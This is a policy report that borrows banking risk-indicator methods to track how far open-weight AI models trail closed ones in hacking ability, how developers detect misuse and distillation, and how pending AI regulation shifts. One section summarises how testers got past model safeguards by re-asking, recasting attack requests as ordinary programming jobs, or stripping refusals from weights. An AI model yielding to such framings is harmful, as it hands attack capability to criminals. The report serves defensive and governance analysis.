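Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the same cycle repeats in every era. A closed developer makes an advance, such as models that reason at length or work as agents, and pulls ahead on new benchmarks that measure it. Competitors work out the method and catch up, and people lose interest in those benchmarks. A lag measured on the old benchmarks therefore looks tiny just as a new advance opens a wide gap. They found that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Three eras give only two such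 comparisons, which is a weak basis for predicting a fourth.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones. These groups only partly overlap, since Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed and Amazon's Ergo is American but open-weight. By Raschka's count, Ergo was 177 days behind on December 3, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

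Finally, closed developers have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these may have reached a given score earlier, in which case the true lag is longer than the published one. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026, and it is hard to say whether a lag should start then or on the day the public could buy something similar. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. A straight trend line like CAISI's would smooth out that jump.

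### Cost, safeguards and use

A capable model that is expensive to run, or that hardly anyone uses, adds less risk than its score suggests. AISI therefore also compared prices. A full attempt on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

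These ratios also depend heavily on which models are compared. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more, depending on the benchmark. Kimi K3 costs $0.95 a task on average, only slightly less than the $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So open-weight models are much cheaper than the best closed models of six months earlier, but not always cheaper than current closed models.

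The price of an attack is a more useful indicator than the price of a task. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in their code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn these published fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The same page reports an earlier finding that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best models of a year before.

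Safeguards are a poor indicator because those on open-weight models can nearly always be bypassed, so they barely distinguish one model from another. When DeepSeek V4 refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when CAISI presented it as an ordinary programming job. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but always failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the government testers' findings on other models point the same way. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can also remove its refusals by altering the weights.

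The capabilities a developer leaves out of a model matter more. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Others could also try to train the ability back in. If the reduction holds, though, the year's shortest general lag, which this model set, is a poor guide to the lag in hacking.

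Use is the hardest to measure. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, handles over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what went through OpenAI's interface for programmers at the end of March. The figure shows that businesses have adopted these models, but it excludes anyone who runs one privately, as criminals have good reason to do. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person can download it many times for automated testing while another downloads it once and passes it to a thousand people.

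### A traffic light for the lag

A developer that wants to act on the lag needs thresholds. AISI suggests starting by treating the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models can find and exploit a certain kind of flaw, their developers can give defenders access first, so that defenders can repair their systems before everyone else gets the same ability.

Suppose defenders need three months to find the flaws that a new model can exploit, two to write the fixes and four to get them installed, nine in all. The developer can also give defenders the model before it goes on general sale, but can't afford to do so for more than four months. If $L$ is the lag in months, counted from the day of general sale, the head start $H$ that defenders need is

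$$H=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } L\ge 9\\[2pt] 9-L & \text{if } 5<L<9\\[2pt] 4 & \text{if } L\le 5\end{cases}$$

The rule works like the countercyclical buffer in reverse, because a smaller lag is more dangerous. A lag above nine months is rated green. Between five and nine months it is amber, and the developer gives defenders a head start to make up the shortfall. Below five months it is red, because even the longest head start the developer can give leaves defenders short of time. These numbers are invented, but defenders could estimate the real ones.

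| Measurement | Lag in months | Light | Head start in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, DeepSeek's figures | 2 | red | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka | 3.1 | red | 4 |
| General average, Epoch AI | 4 | red | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 in hacking, CAISI | 4.3 | red | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 overall, CAISI | 6.1 | amber | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.3 in hacking, Barry | 6.5 | amber | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.2 on the network attack, AISI | 6.7 | amber | 2.3 |
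| DeepSeek V4 overall, CAISI | 8 | amber | 1 |

The colour depends on the source. In May, a company that wanted to avoid the longest head start could have cited CAISI and held its model back for one month, while a more worried company could have cited Epoch AI and held its model back for four months. CAISI alone gives two colours for GLM-5.2. Silicon Valley Bank could choose its assumption about deposits in much the same way, and revisions to the credit-to-GDP gap caused a similar problem.

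None of the sources gives a green light, so all of them imply that defenders need some head start. AISI's 2025 range of six to ten months would have included green. A developer that acted only on changes in one source would have noticed the tightening with any source except Epoch AI's general index, where the average rose from three months to four.

Anthropic says that an open-weight model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview arrived about five months later, counting from the limited release to defenders in April. Those five months already include the defenders' head start, so adding a head start under the formula would count it twice. A developer should also use the lag as measured on the day the weights come out. If it used a lag that kept growing until a better open-weight model appeared, and none did, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would pass five months at the end of January 2027 and the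 light would turn from red to amber, though anybody could still download the same model.

### Acting on a short lag

A bank that crosses a risk threshold knows it needs more capital. With open-weight models, the right response is open to argument. A developer could treat a short lag as a reason to relax its safeguards or as a reason to do more for defenders, so the rule has to specify the response in advance. It makes most sense to tie the lag to defenders' head start and to spending on defence, and to leave the developer's safeguards unchanged. Relaxing them would give attackers an easier source of help during the months that defenders need.

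Anthropic has already tried the head start through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding flaws is only the first part of the work, because a flaw remains useful to attackers until users install the fix. The Firefox experiment also shows that a published fix can reveal to attackers where to look. When the light is red, the developer could therefore do the most good by helping software makers write and deliver fixes faster, rather than by finding more flaws. It should also warn its government and large customers, and drop any claim that limiting access to its own model keeps the ability away from criminals.

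Open-weight developers can give others more time to prepare by announcing a model before they release its weights. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, because the model was so good at hacking (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Moonshot announced both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 days before it planned to publish their weights. Two weeks is far too short to repair much software, but a closed developer could use the announcement as a trigger to convene a committee, test the new model through the maker's own service, and decide what to do before the weights appear. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in a week.

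### Choosing a source for each decision

AISI's measurements of the head start are the best available. It has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and tests long attacks as well as single skills, which is closer to what criminals need. Its simulated networks have no defenders who notice an intruder, so it may overstate what models could do in practice, but this affects open and closed models alike. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to get their best performance. Its July analysis was the first it had published on the head start, so a developer would need another measure between editions, and Epoch AI's cyber index would be adequate.

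CAISI's reports suit a developer that wants to argue from marginal risk. They examine one named model in detail, including tests that its maker couldn't have trained on and checks on how easily it helps with harmful requests. The developer would have to show that a particular model can already do the particular harmful thing. CAISI's separate results for each field come closest to showing that, while an overall lag of eight months wouldn't help. CAISI is part of a government that sees Chinese AI companies as rivals, but it publishes its method and most of its scores, so others can check much of its work.

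Epoch AI's general index and Raschka's calculation are quick, public and good enough for decisions about prices, investment or release timing. A maker's own benchmarks are useful mainly as a sign that someone should test the model. Before the next model appears, a developer should write down which source it will use, the version of the index and how it will count days, and have someone outside the product team approve any change.

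None of these measurements covers biological weapons, which are among the main concerns in most safety frameworks. AISI warns against extending its results on hacking to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, but it did not measure whether the answers were correct. Open-weight models are close behind on CAISI's science benchmarks, but those test general knowledge. To estimate how far open-weight models lag in biology, a developer would have to test each new one itself with the private questions it uses on its own models.

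## Can an AI developer track adversaries as banks do?

The criminals and spies who misuse AI hide what they do, unlike the makers of open-weight models. Banks also face hidden attackers, so they collect threat intelligence, which is evidence about who is attacking or misusing a system, and how. They pool this evidence to set a shared alert level and use it to decide how to test their own defences.

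### A shared alert level

Banks share attack reports through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a membership body with more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries, according to FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). A bank that is attacked can send in a description, which FS-ISAC passes to other members without naming the bank. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, each report carries a colour that limits who may see it. Only the original recipients may see a red report, while an amber one goes to staff at member firms who need it. FS-ISAC shares a report with governments only if the bank that sent it agrees. It also keeps regulators out of its channels, except for authorised staff who need the information to protect their own systems. Without these limits, a bank that feared a fine or bad publicity would have good reason not to report an attack.

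FS-ISAC also publishes a Cyber Threat Level with five grades. In each of three regions (the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe with the Middle East and Africa), a committee of experts from its members sets the level, and the global level is the average of the three. *Small Firms Cybersecurity Guidance* (2017), from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, reprints the 34 steps that FS-ISAC drew up for the grades in 2006. Each grade adds steps to those for the grades below it.

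| Level | Examples of the steps it adds |
|---|---|
| Low | Keep an emergency plan, train staff, install software fixes |
| Guarded | Remind staff to report unusual activity, update security plans |
| Elevated | Review all critical systems, check logs and back up files more often |
| High | Review critical systems at once, consider suspending non-critical accounts |
| Severe | Consider monitoring around the clock and cutting non-essential connections |

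FS-ISAC was already reviewing this scheme in 2017, and its later notices gave more specific advice. In May 2024 the Americas committee voted to raise its level from guarded to elevated because Scattered Spider, the criminal group that had broken into MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment, was attacking financial firms. In its *Community Institution & Associations Risk Summary Report* (2024), FS-ISAC told members that extra security measures "may be warranted" and pointed them to its existing guidance on the group. Members voted to bring the level back down about two weeks later, according to American Banker's *FS-ISAC report warns of rising fraud and supply chain risks*.

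The level is thus a key risk indicator with a set response, but a vote serves as its threshold and the response is voluntary. It also rarely changes. In 2025 every region stayed at guarded, except for a brief rise in two of them over Scattered Spider and the fighting in the Middle East. Members probably notice a rise because it is rare, but they can't use the level to tell whether one quiet month was more dangerous than another. The global average also hides regional rises. If the Americas went up two grades to high while the other regions stayed at guarded, the average would rise by only two thirds of a grade.

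The individual reports can be more useful than the level. Two reports on North Koreans posing as remote IT workers helped one member spot an impostor who had applied for 12 jobs there. New York's financial regulator has its own version of a raised level. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it advised firms in May 2026 on what to consider in a "heightened" threat environment, when cyber risks are "significantly elevated", but the guidance creates no new legal requirements.

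### Tests that copy real attackers

British regulators have used threat intelligence more forcefully since 2014, through the CBEST scheme. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes how an independent intelligence firm works out which attackers could plausibly target a bank and what they could learn about it, then writes attack scenarios. A second firm carries out those attacks on the bank's live systems. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so it also tests whether the bank's defenders notice the attack. Regulators choose most of the banks, watch the test and supervise the repairs.

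The European Central Bank published a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), testers follow at least three scenarios. At most one may depart from what known attackers do, for example by using a method that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests, normally at least every three years, for banks that regulators class as systemically important. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that the law states what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU, which isn't binding, describes how to carry it out.

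Real attackers can prepare for months and ignore the law, whereas the intelligence phase of a TIBER-EU test takes four to six weeks. To compensate, a bank may give the testers some initial access or information. The 2025 analysis of CBEST tests found that firms often failed to keep their systems securely configured, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. Those firms probably needed to fix such basic problems more than they needed to know who might attack them.

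### What AI developers publish

AI developers see hostile activity when people use their models for it, and the largest companies publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers some of the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven subjects are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

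| Who | Aim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Intelligence from more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Stopped the activity |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Data theft and extortion | Banned accounts, worked with authorities and victims |
| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Hunan province | Espionage against roughly 50 organisations | Banned accounts, added monitoring |
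| Russian-speaking criminals | Theft from about 30 AI companies, and access to an unreleased Claude model | Stopped the activity; the group never reached the model |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Data from European political parties, media and think tanks | Stopped the activity |
| Operator of fake dating apps | Money from American users | Banned accounts, gave details to Apple, Google and other AI developers |

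Anthropic says it also strengthened its safeguards after each case. It chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent ordinary misuse. It mainly concludes that the skill seen in an attack no longer shows who is behind it, because AI let a lone hacktivist run a campaign that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. So anyone who rates attackers by their resources, as a bank rates countries by their reserves, would underestimate those with few resources.

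OpenAI's reports contain similar cases. In February the company banned a network, apparently in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026). The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had reported that hostile users increasingly seemed to work with several AI models at once.

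Google has the widest view because it also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire after they've been hacked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, combines Mandiant's findings with what Google sees on Gemini. That month Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the plan. A later tracker, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers misuse of AI tools that Google doesn't make.

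### Distillation as a countable threat

Most hostile activity is hard to count, because a case can be one message or a year of espionage. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is easier to count because it takes enormous numbers of requests, all of which pass through the developer's servers. Researchers often use it legitimately, for example to turn their own large model into a smaller and cheaper one. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it secretly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Whoever copies a model this way saves time and computing power, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

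Distillation also affects how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In a post Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese companies partly get around American limits on chip sales. He thinks it can bring their models within a few months of the leading American ones, though not level with them.

Anthropic alleges that seven Chinese companies ran such campaigns against Claude after February 2026, and gives totals for five of them. An exchange is one request and Claude's reply. The daily averages are based on reading "between May and July" as all 92 days.

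| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot ranks second by total and DeepSeek second by daily average, so the ranking depends on the period Anthropic chose to report. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two companies. It says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models. Exchanges that a company buys from someone else don't show up as its own requests.

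Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The totals may therefore include traffic that was never used for training.

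These are a competitor's allegations. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns "with high confidence", but outsiders can't check its count of exchanges against the logs. Google reported similar activity on a much smaller scale, with more than 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Google blamed private firms and researchers, not state hacking groups, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI*. The two figures aren't comparable, since Google counted one kind of prompt and Anthropic counted whole campaigns.

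The number of exchanges is also a weak guide to the damage. Anthropic's research found that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can significantly improve a model. Alibaba sent more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to the best closed models this year.

### Why the counts mislead

Suppose hostile groups run 1,000 campaigns a year on a developer's platform and the developer finds 200. The developer then doubles its investigations team and finds 400. The count has doubled although the danger hasn't changed. A developer that promised to tighten its safeguards whenever the count passed 300 would be penalised for the extra work, and might decide to investigate less.

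The number of banned accounts is no better as a measure of hostile activity. Zhipu sent more than three million exchanges in ten days, and Anthropic caught it rotating through 273 accounts in a campaign that also lasted ten days. Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts to send about 400,000 exchanges. A developer that counted bans would have ranked Xiaomi as the larger problem.

A fall in the count is just as hard to interpret, because attackers may have given up or may have moved to an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer can see them. Some criminals use credentials stolen from legitimate customers, so their requests look like the customers' own. Anthropic found one hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen credentials.

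Attackers also respond to the defences, whereas an economic indicator like unemployment doesn't change because a bank monitors it. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell the companies' campaigns apart.

### Measures that hold up better

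A developer can correct its count if it knows what share of hostile activity it catches, and tests modelled on CBEST could supply that share. An outside firm would write scenarios from recent threat reports, and testers would act them out on the live service without the investigations team knowing. If the developer finds $n$ real campaigns and catches a share $d$ of the test campaigns, its estimate of the true number is

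$$N = \frac{n}{d}$$

A developer that catches 30 of 50 test campaigns has a detection rate of 60 percent. If it found 300 real campaigns that year, dividing by that rate gives an estimated total of 500. If it catches 40 of the 50 test campaigns the next year and finds 400 real ones, the estimate is still 500. The number found rose by a third only because detection improved. Testers who are clumsier than real attackers would make the detection rate look too high and the estimate too low, so the test scenarios need regular updating. The estimate would still exclude users who have moved to open-weight models.

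Evidence from victims covers those users too. Firms like Mandiant can work out how long an intruder took to get from first access to stealing data, whatever software the intruder used. Anthropic reports that one theft from a software company took only hours. If that time keeps shrinking across many break-ins, defenders have less time to react, and changes in a developer's monitoring can't explain the trend. Banks are already acting on a similar concern. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* tells members to assume that attackers are already exploiting a new flaw, and to fix it within hours or days. But victims often can't tell which AI model helped the intruder, so the time from access to theft measures the overall danger, not one developer's share of it.

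A first confirmed case is also a useful indicator when many attacks go undetected, because one well-documented case proves that such an attack is possible. Google's report of an AI-developed attack could have served as a trigger. A developer could decide in advance to review its cyber safeguards within, say, two weeks of the first confirmed case. Such a trigger works only once, though, and other attacks may have gone unnoticed by the time anyone confirms one.

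An AI developer would also benefit from recording where blocked users go. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, whose safeguards degraded the attempt. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This supports the argument behind the competitor clauses in safety frameworks, that informed attackers look for the least protected model. But one of the less protected models was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could strengthen that model's safeguards without waiting for competitors.

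### What shared reporting would add

No developer can follow a blocked user to another company's model, so that measure depends on developers sharing information. Anthropic says it has already passed details of several cases to other AI developers, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, lists forums for voluntary disclosure among the ways developers discuss extreme risks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile activity is seldom limited to one platform, which is the practical reason for sharing.

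Shared lists would also allow an estimate of how many groups nobody has found. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one developer has identified 40 hostile groups and another has identified 30, with 12 on both lists. The first developer found 12 of the second's 30, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of all groups, its 40 groups imply a total of

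$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The two lists together contain 58 groups, so about 42 would be unknown to both companies. The method assumes that being caught by one company doesn't make a group more likely to be caught by the other. But careless groups get caught by both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The companies would also have to agree on when two accounts belong to the same group.

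FS-ISAC's rules would be a good starting point for such an exchange, particularly its limits on passing reports to governments and its ban on discussing prices or business plans, which protects members from antitrust claims. Its anonymity would be harder to reproduce. A bank can stay anonymous among 5,000 members, but the Frontier Model Forum's report on extreme risks names only six companies as members, so anyone could guess that a report of an attempt to copy Claude came from Anthropic.

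A government body could hold the lists instead and publish only the totals. Firms can already sign up for warnings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about threats to their networks, and the Centre uses some sources that are unavailable elsewhere. The body holding the lists could also add what it learns from victims, including attacks that didn't involve a commercial model. Developers might tell a government less than they would tell one another, especially if it also regulates them. For the same reason, FS-ISAC lets each bank decide what to pass on.

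### Country bans and country limits

Banks respond to risky countries by capping what they lend there. Anthropic bars users in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, from its models. When it sees signs that an account is operating from one of them or is reselling Claude, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail. These identity checks are closer to the extra checks that banks apply to countries on Financial Action Task Force lists than to lending limits.

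A developer's ban has one important weakness that a bank's lending limit doesn't, which is that it works only if the developer can tell where its users are, and banned users have a strong reason to mislead it. A lending limit caps the bank's losses even if the country's rating is badly wrong. The 5,380 accounts that Anthropic says Moonshot used mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Treating those two countries as risky would burden many honest customers, and the resellers would move elsewhere.

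A user's country also predicts hostility less well than a borrower's country predicts repayment. A shortage of dollars affects every borrower in a country, but most people in China have nothing to do with distillation, and a French-speaking hacktivist may well live somewhere Claude is available. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by tracing suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and acting against the whole organisation. Banks similarly add up their loans to companies under common control and treat those companies as one borrower.

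A developer could borrow the limit by capping how much any unverified account can use, wherever the account appears to be. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. If each unverified account were capped at 100 a day, the same accounts would have sent about 350,000, and the operators would have needed some 30,000 accounts to match the original volume. Legitimate new customers with heavy workloads would have to verify their identity first, and some would go to a competitor. The cap also wouldn't stop thieves who use a verified customer's credentials, so the developer would need a second limit on sudden jumps in any one customer's use, much as card issuers block a card when its spending pattern changes abruptly.

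## Can changes in regulation be tracked as a risk indicator?

Changes in regulation are easier to track than attackers' plans because governments usually announce new rules long before they apply. A regulator publishes a proposal, takes comments, issues a final text and sets a start date, often over several years. A firm can still be unprepared if it starts too late, or if the text or the date changes along the way. Banks therefore keep a register of rules that are not yet in force.

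### How banks track pending rules

Each line of the register covers one rule and records the expected dates, the parts of the bank it will affect, and the manager who has to get them ready. British regulators supply much of this information in the Financial Services Regulatory Initiatives Forum's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026). Nine public bodies, including the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), compile the Grid twice a year to show what they plan for the next 24 months. The May 2026 edition lists 135 initiatives. For each one, the Grid lists the lead body and the next milestones, and rates the likely impact on firms as higher, lower or unknown. It also flags any initiative whose timing has changed since the previous edition, and an annex lists those finished or stopped.

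One of the 135 goes back to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. In March 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which also supervises British banks, proposed liquidity rules to help banks survive faster withdrawals than regulators had seen before 2023. It planned to publish the final rules in the last quarter of 2026 and phase them in from January 2027. An invented bank might have had this line in its register at the start of October:

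| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Final text expected | By the end of December 2026 |
| Start expected | January 2027, in phases |
| Impact rating in the Grid | Unknown |
| Businesses affected | Treasury, retail deposits |
| Owner | Group treasurer |
| Estimated cost | £3 million |
| Work remaining | 5 months |

The most useful number to take from this is the slack:

$$\text{slack} = \text{months until the rule applies} - \text{months of work left}$$

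If a rule takes effect in three months and the bank needs five months to comply, the slack is minus two months. The bank could rate any rule with less than three months of slack amber, and rate any rule with negative slack red and send it to the chief risk officer. This works like any other key risk indicator, and the bank can increase the slack by assigning more people to the work.

The number of pending rules is easier to collect but less informative. According to the FCA's *Regulators Forum publishes Regulatory Initiatives Grid to support innovation and stability*, one earlier edition of the grid had 124 initiatives, 13 percent fewer than the edition before it. But a single large item, such as the remaining Basel capital standards, can take more work than dozens of guidance notes.

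### What a register cannot predict

No bank can calculate whether regulators will keep to their plans. Most of the Basel 3.1 standards will apply in Britain from January 1, 2027, about nine years after the Basel Committee agreed them, and the Prudential Regulation Authority has delayed one part, on banks' own models of market risk, by another year. The Financial Conduct Authority consulted in 2024 on extending its sustainability disclosure rules to portfolio managers, then said a year later that it was the wrong time to finalise them. The government promises to legislate for some reforms only when Parliament has time. Writing in *Regulation Redux*, Gavin Stewart, a former regulator, counted nearly 40 rescheduled initiatives in a single edition of the Regulatory Initiatives Grid. Counts like this give a bank a rough idea of how often rules are delayed, but not which ones will be.

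A rule can also change late in the process. The PRA proposed to apply its leverage rule, which limits a bank's total borrowing, to banks with more than £70 billion of retail deposits, but set the final threshold at £75 billion. A bank with £72 billion and few foreign assets would have stayed subject to the rule under the proposal, but not under the final version.

The bank still has to decide when to start work. Suppose complying costs $c$ at a normal pace and $C$ in a rush, the rule arrives on time with probability $q$, and regulators drop it with probability $x$. If they only delay it, the bank has to do the work anyway, so the early start wastes nothing. Starting now is then cheaper on average when

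$$q\,(C-c) > x\,c$$

Suppose a bank would spend £3 million to comply with a rule at a normal pace and £5 million in a rush. If there is a 50 percent chance that the rule arrives on time and a 20 percent chance that regulators drop it, starting now saves an expected £1 million in rush costs and wastes an expected £0.6 million, so the bank should start. The chance of a delay alone is a poor reason to wait, but the chance of a late change in the rule's content is a better one, because such a change can waste the early work just as a cancellation would.

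### A year of AI rules

An AI developer could keep the same kind of register. This table compares what it would have contained in December 2025 with the state of regulation on December 5, 2026.

| Item | Expected in December 2025 | Position now | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Both in effect | None |
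| EU duty to mark AI-generated output, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | In effect since December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026, with a delay proposed | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027, with a delay proposed | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | In effect since that date | None |
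| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | None, but a different text |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | No date | No date; bill in committee | Cannot be measured |
| US restrictions on Chinese open-weight models | No date | No date; no general ban | Cannot be measured |

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. These include screening job applicants and scoring borrowers, so many banks follow the duties too. The European Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, lists the new dates that lawmakers agreed. The EU published the change on July 24, 2026, to take effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Garrigues. The duties for general-purpose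 models, which matter most to frontier developers in Europe, kept their dates.

For eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. By the formula above, most should have kept preparing, since nobody was proposing to drop the duties altogether. But without the standards they could not be sure what to build, so some of the work was likely to be wasted. The missing standards were a better guide to when the duties would take effect than the official date. A developer could add a column to its register for whatever must exist before a rule can work, such as a standard, a budget or a newly appointed regulator. This suggestion is based on only one case.

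"The EU delayed its AI law" would also be a misleading entry, because the same amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists two new prohibitions that began on December 2. Even the marking duty has two dates, since systems that went on sale on or after August 2 had to comply immediately (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

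New York's RAISE Act shows the opposite problem. Its start date stayed the same, but its content changed. The law will require large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, much as SB 53 does in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave January 1, 2027 as the expected start date. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state also changed its definition of a large developer to match California's, which is based on revenue above $500 million. A register that tracked only dates would have missed these changes. More changes may follow, because a new office in the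 state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Washington's undated plans

The federal effort to override state AI laws moved furthest, but it had no date that could change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill with a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that an override would need support from both parties.

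In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California and New York laws, and a newer one in Illinois, as targets. The bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

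By November 19, Trahan was calling for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends. A developer that had expected the state laws to disappear would now have to plan for the stricter ones to remain.

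States can also loosen their AI rules without a federal law requiring it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to the public, while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were still pending. Any company that had prepared for the old law's testing duties had done work it no longer needed.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, reports spread that officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that by October the US government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, or issued a comprehensive new policy on distillation. Zhou sees the government moving towards narrower steps, such as limits on what public bodies may buy. Khawam (2026), in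 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at certain chokepoints.

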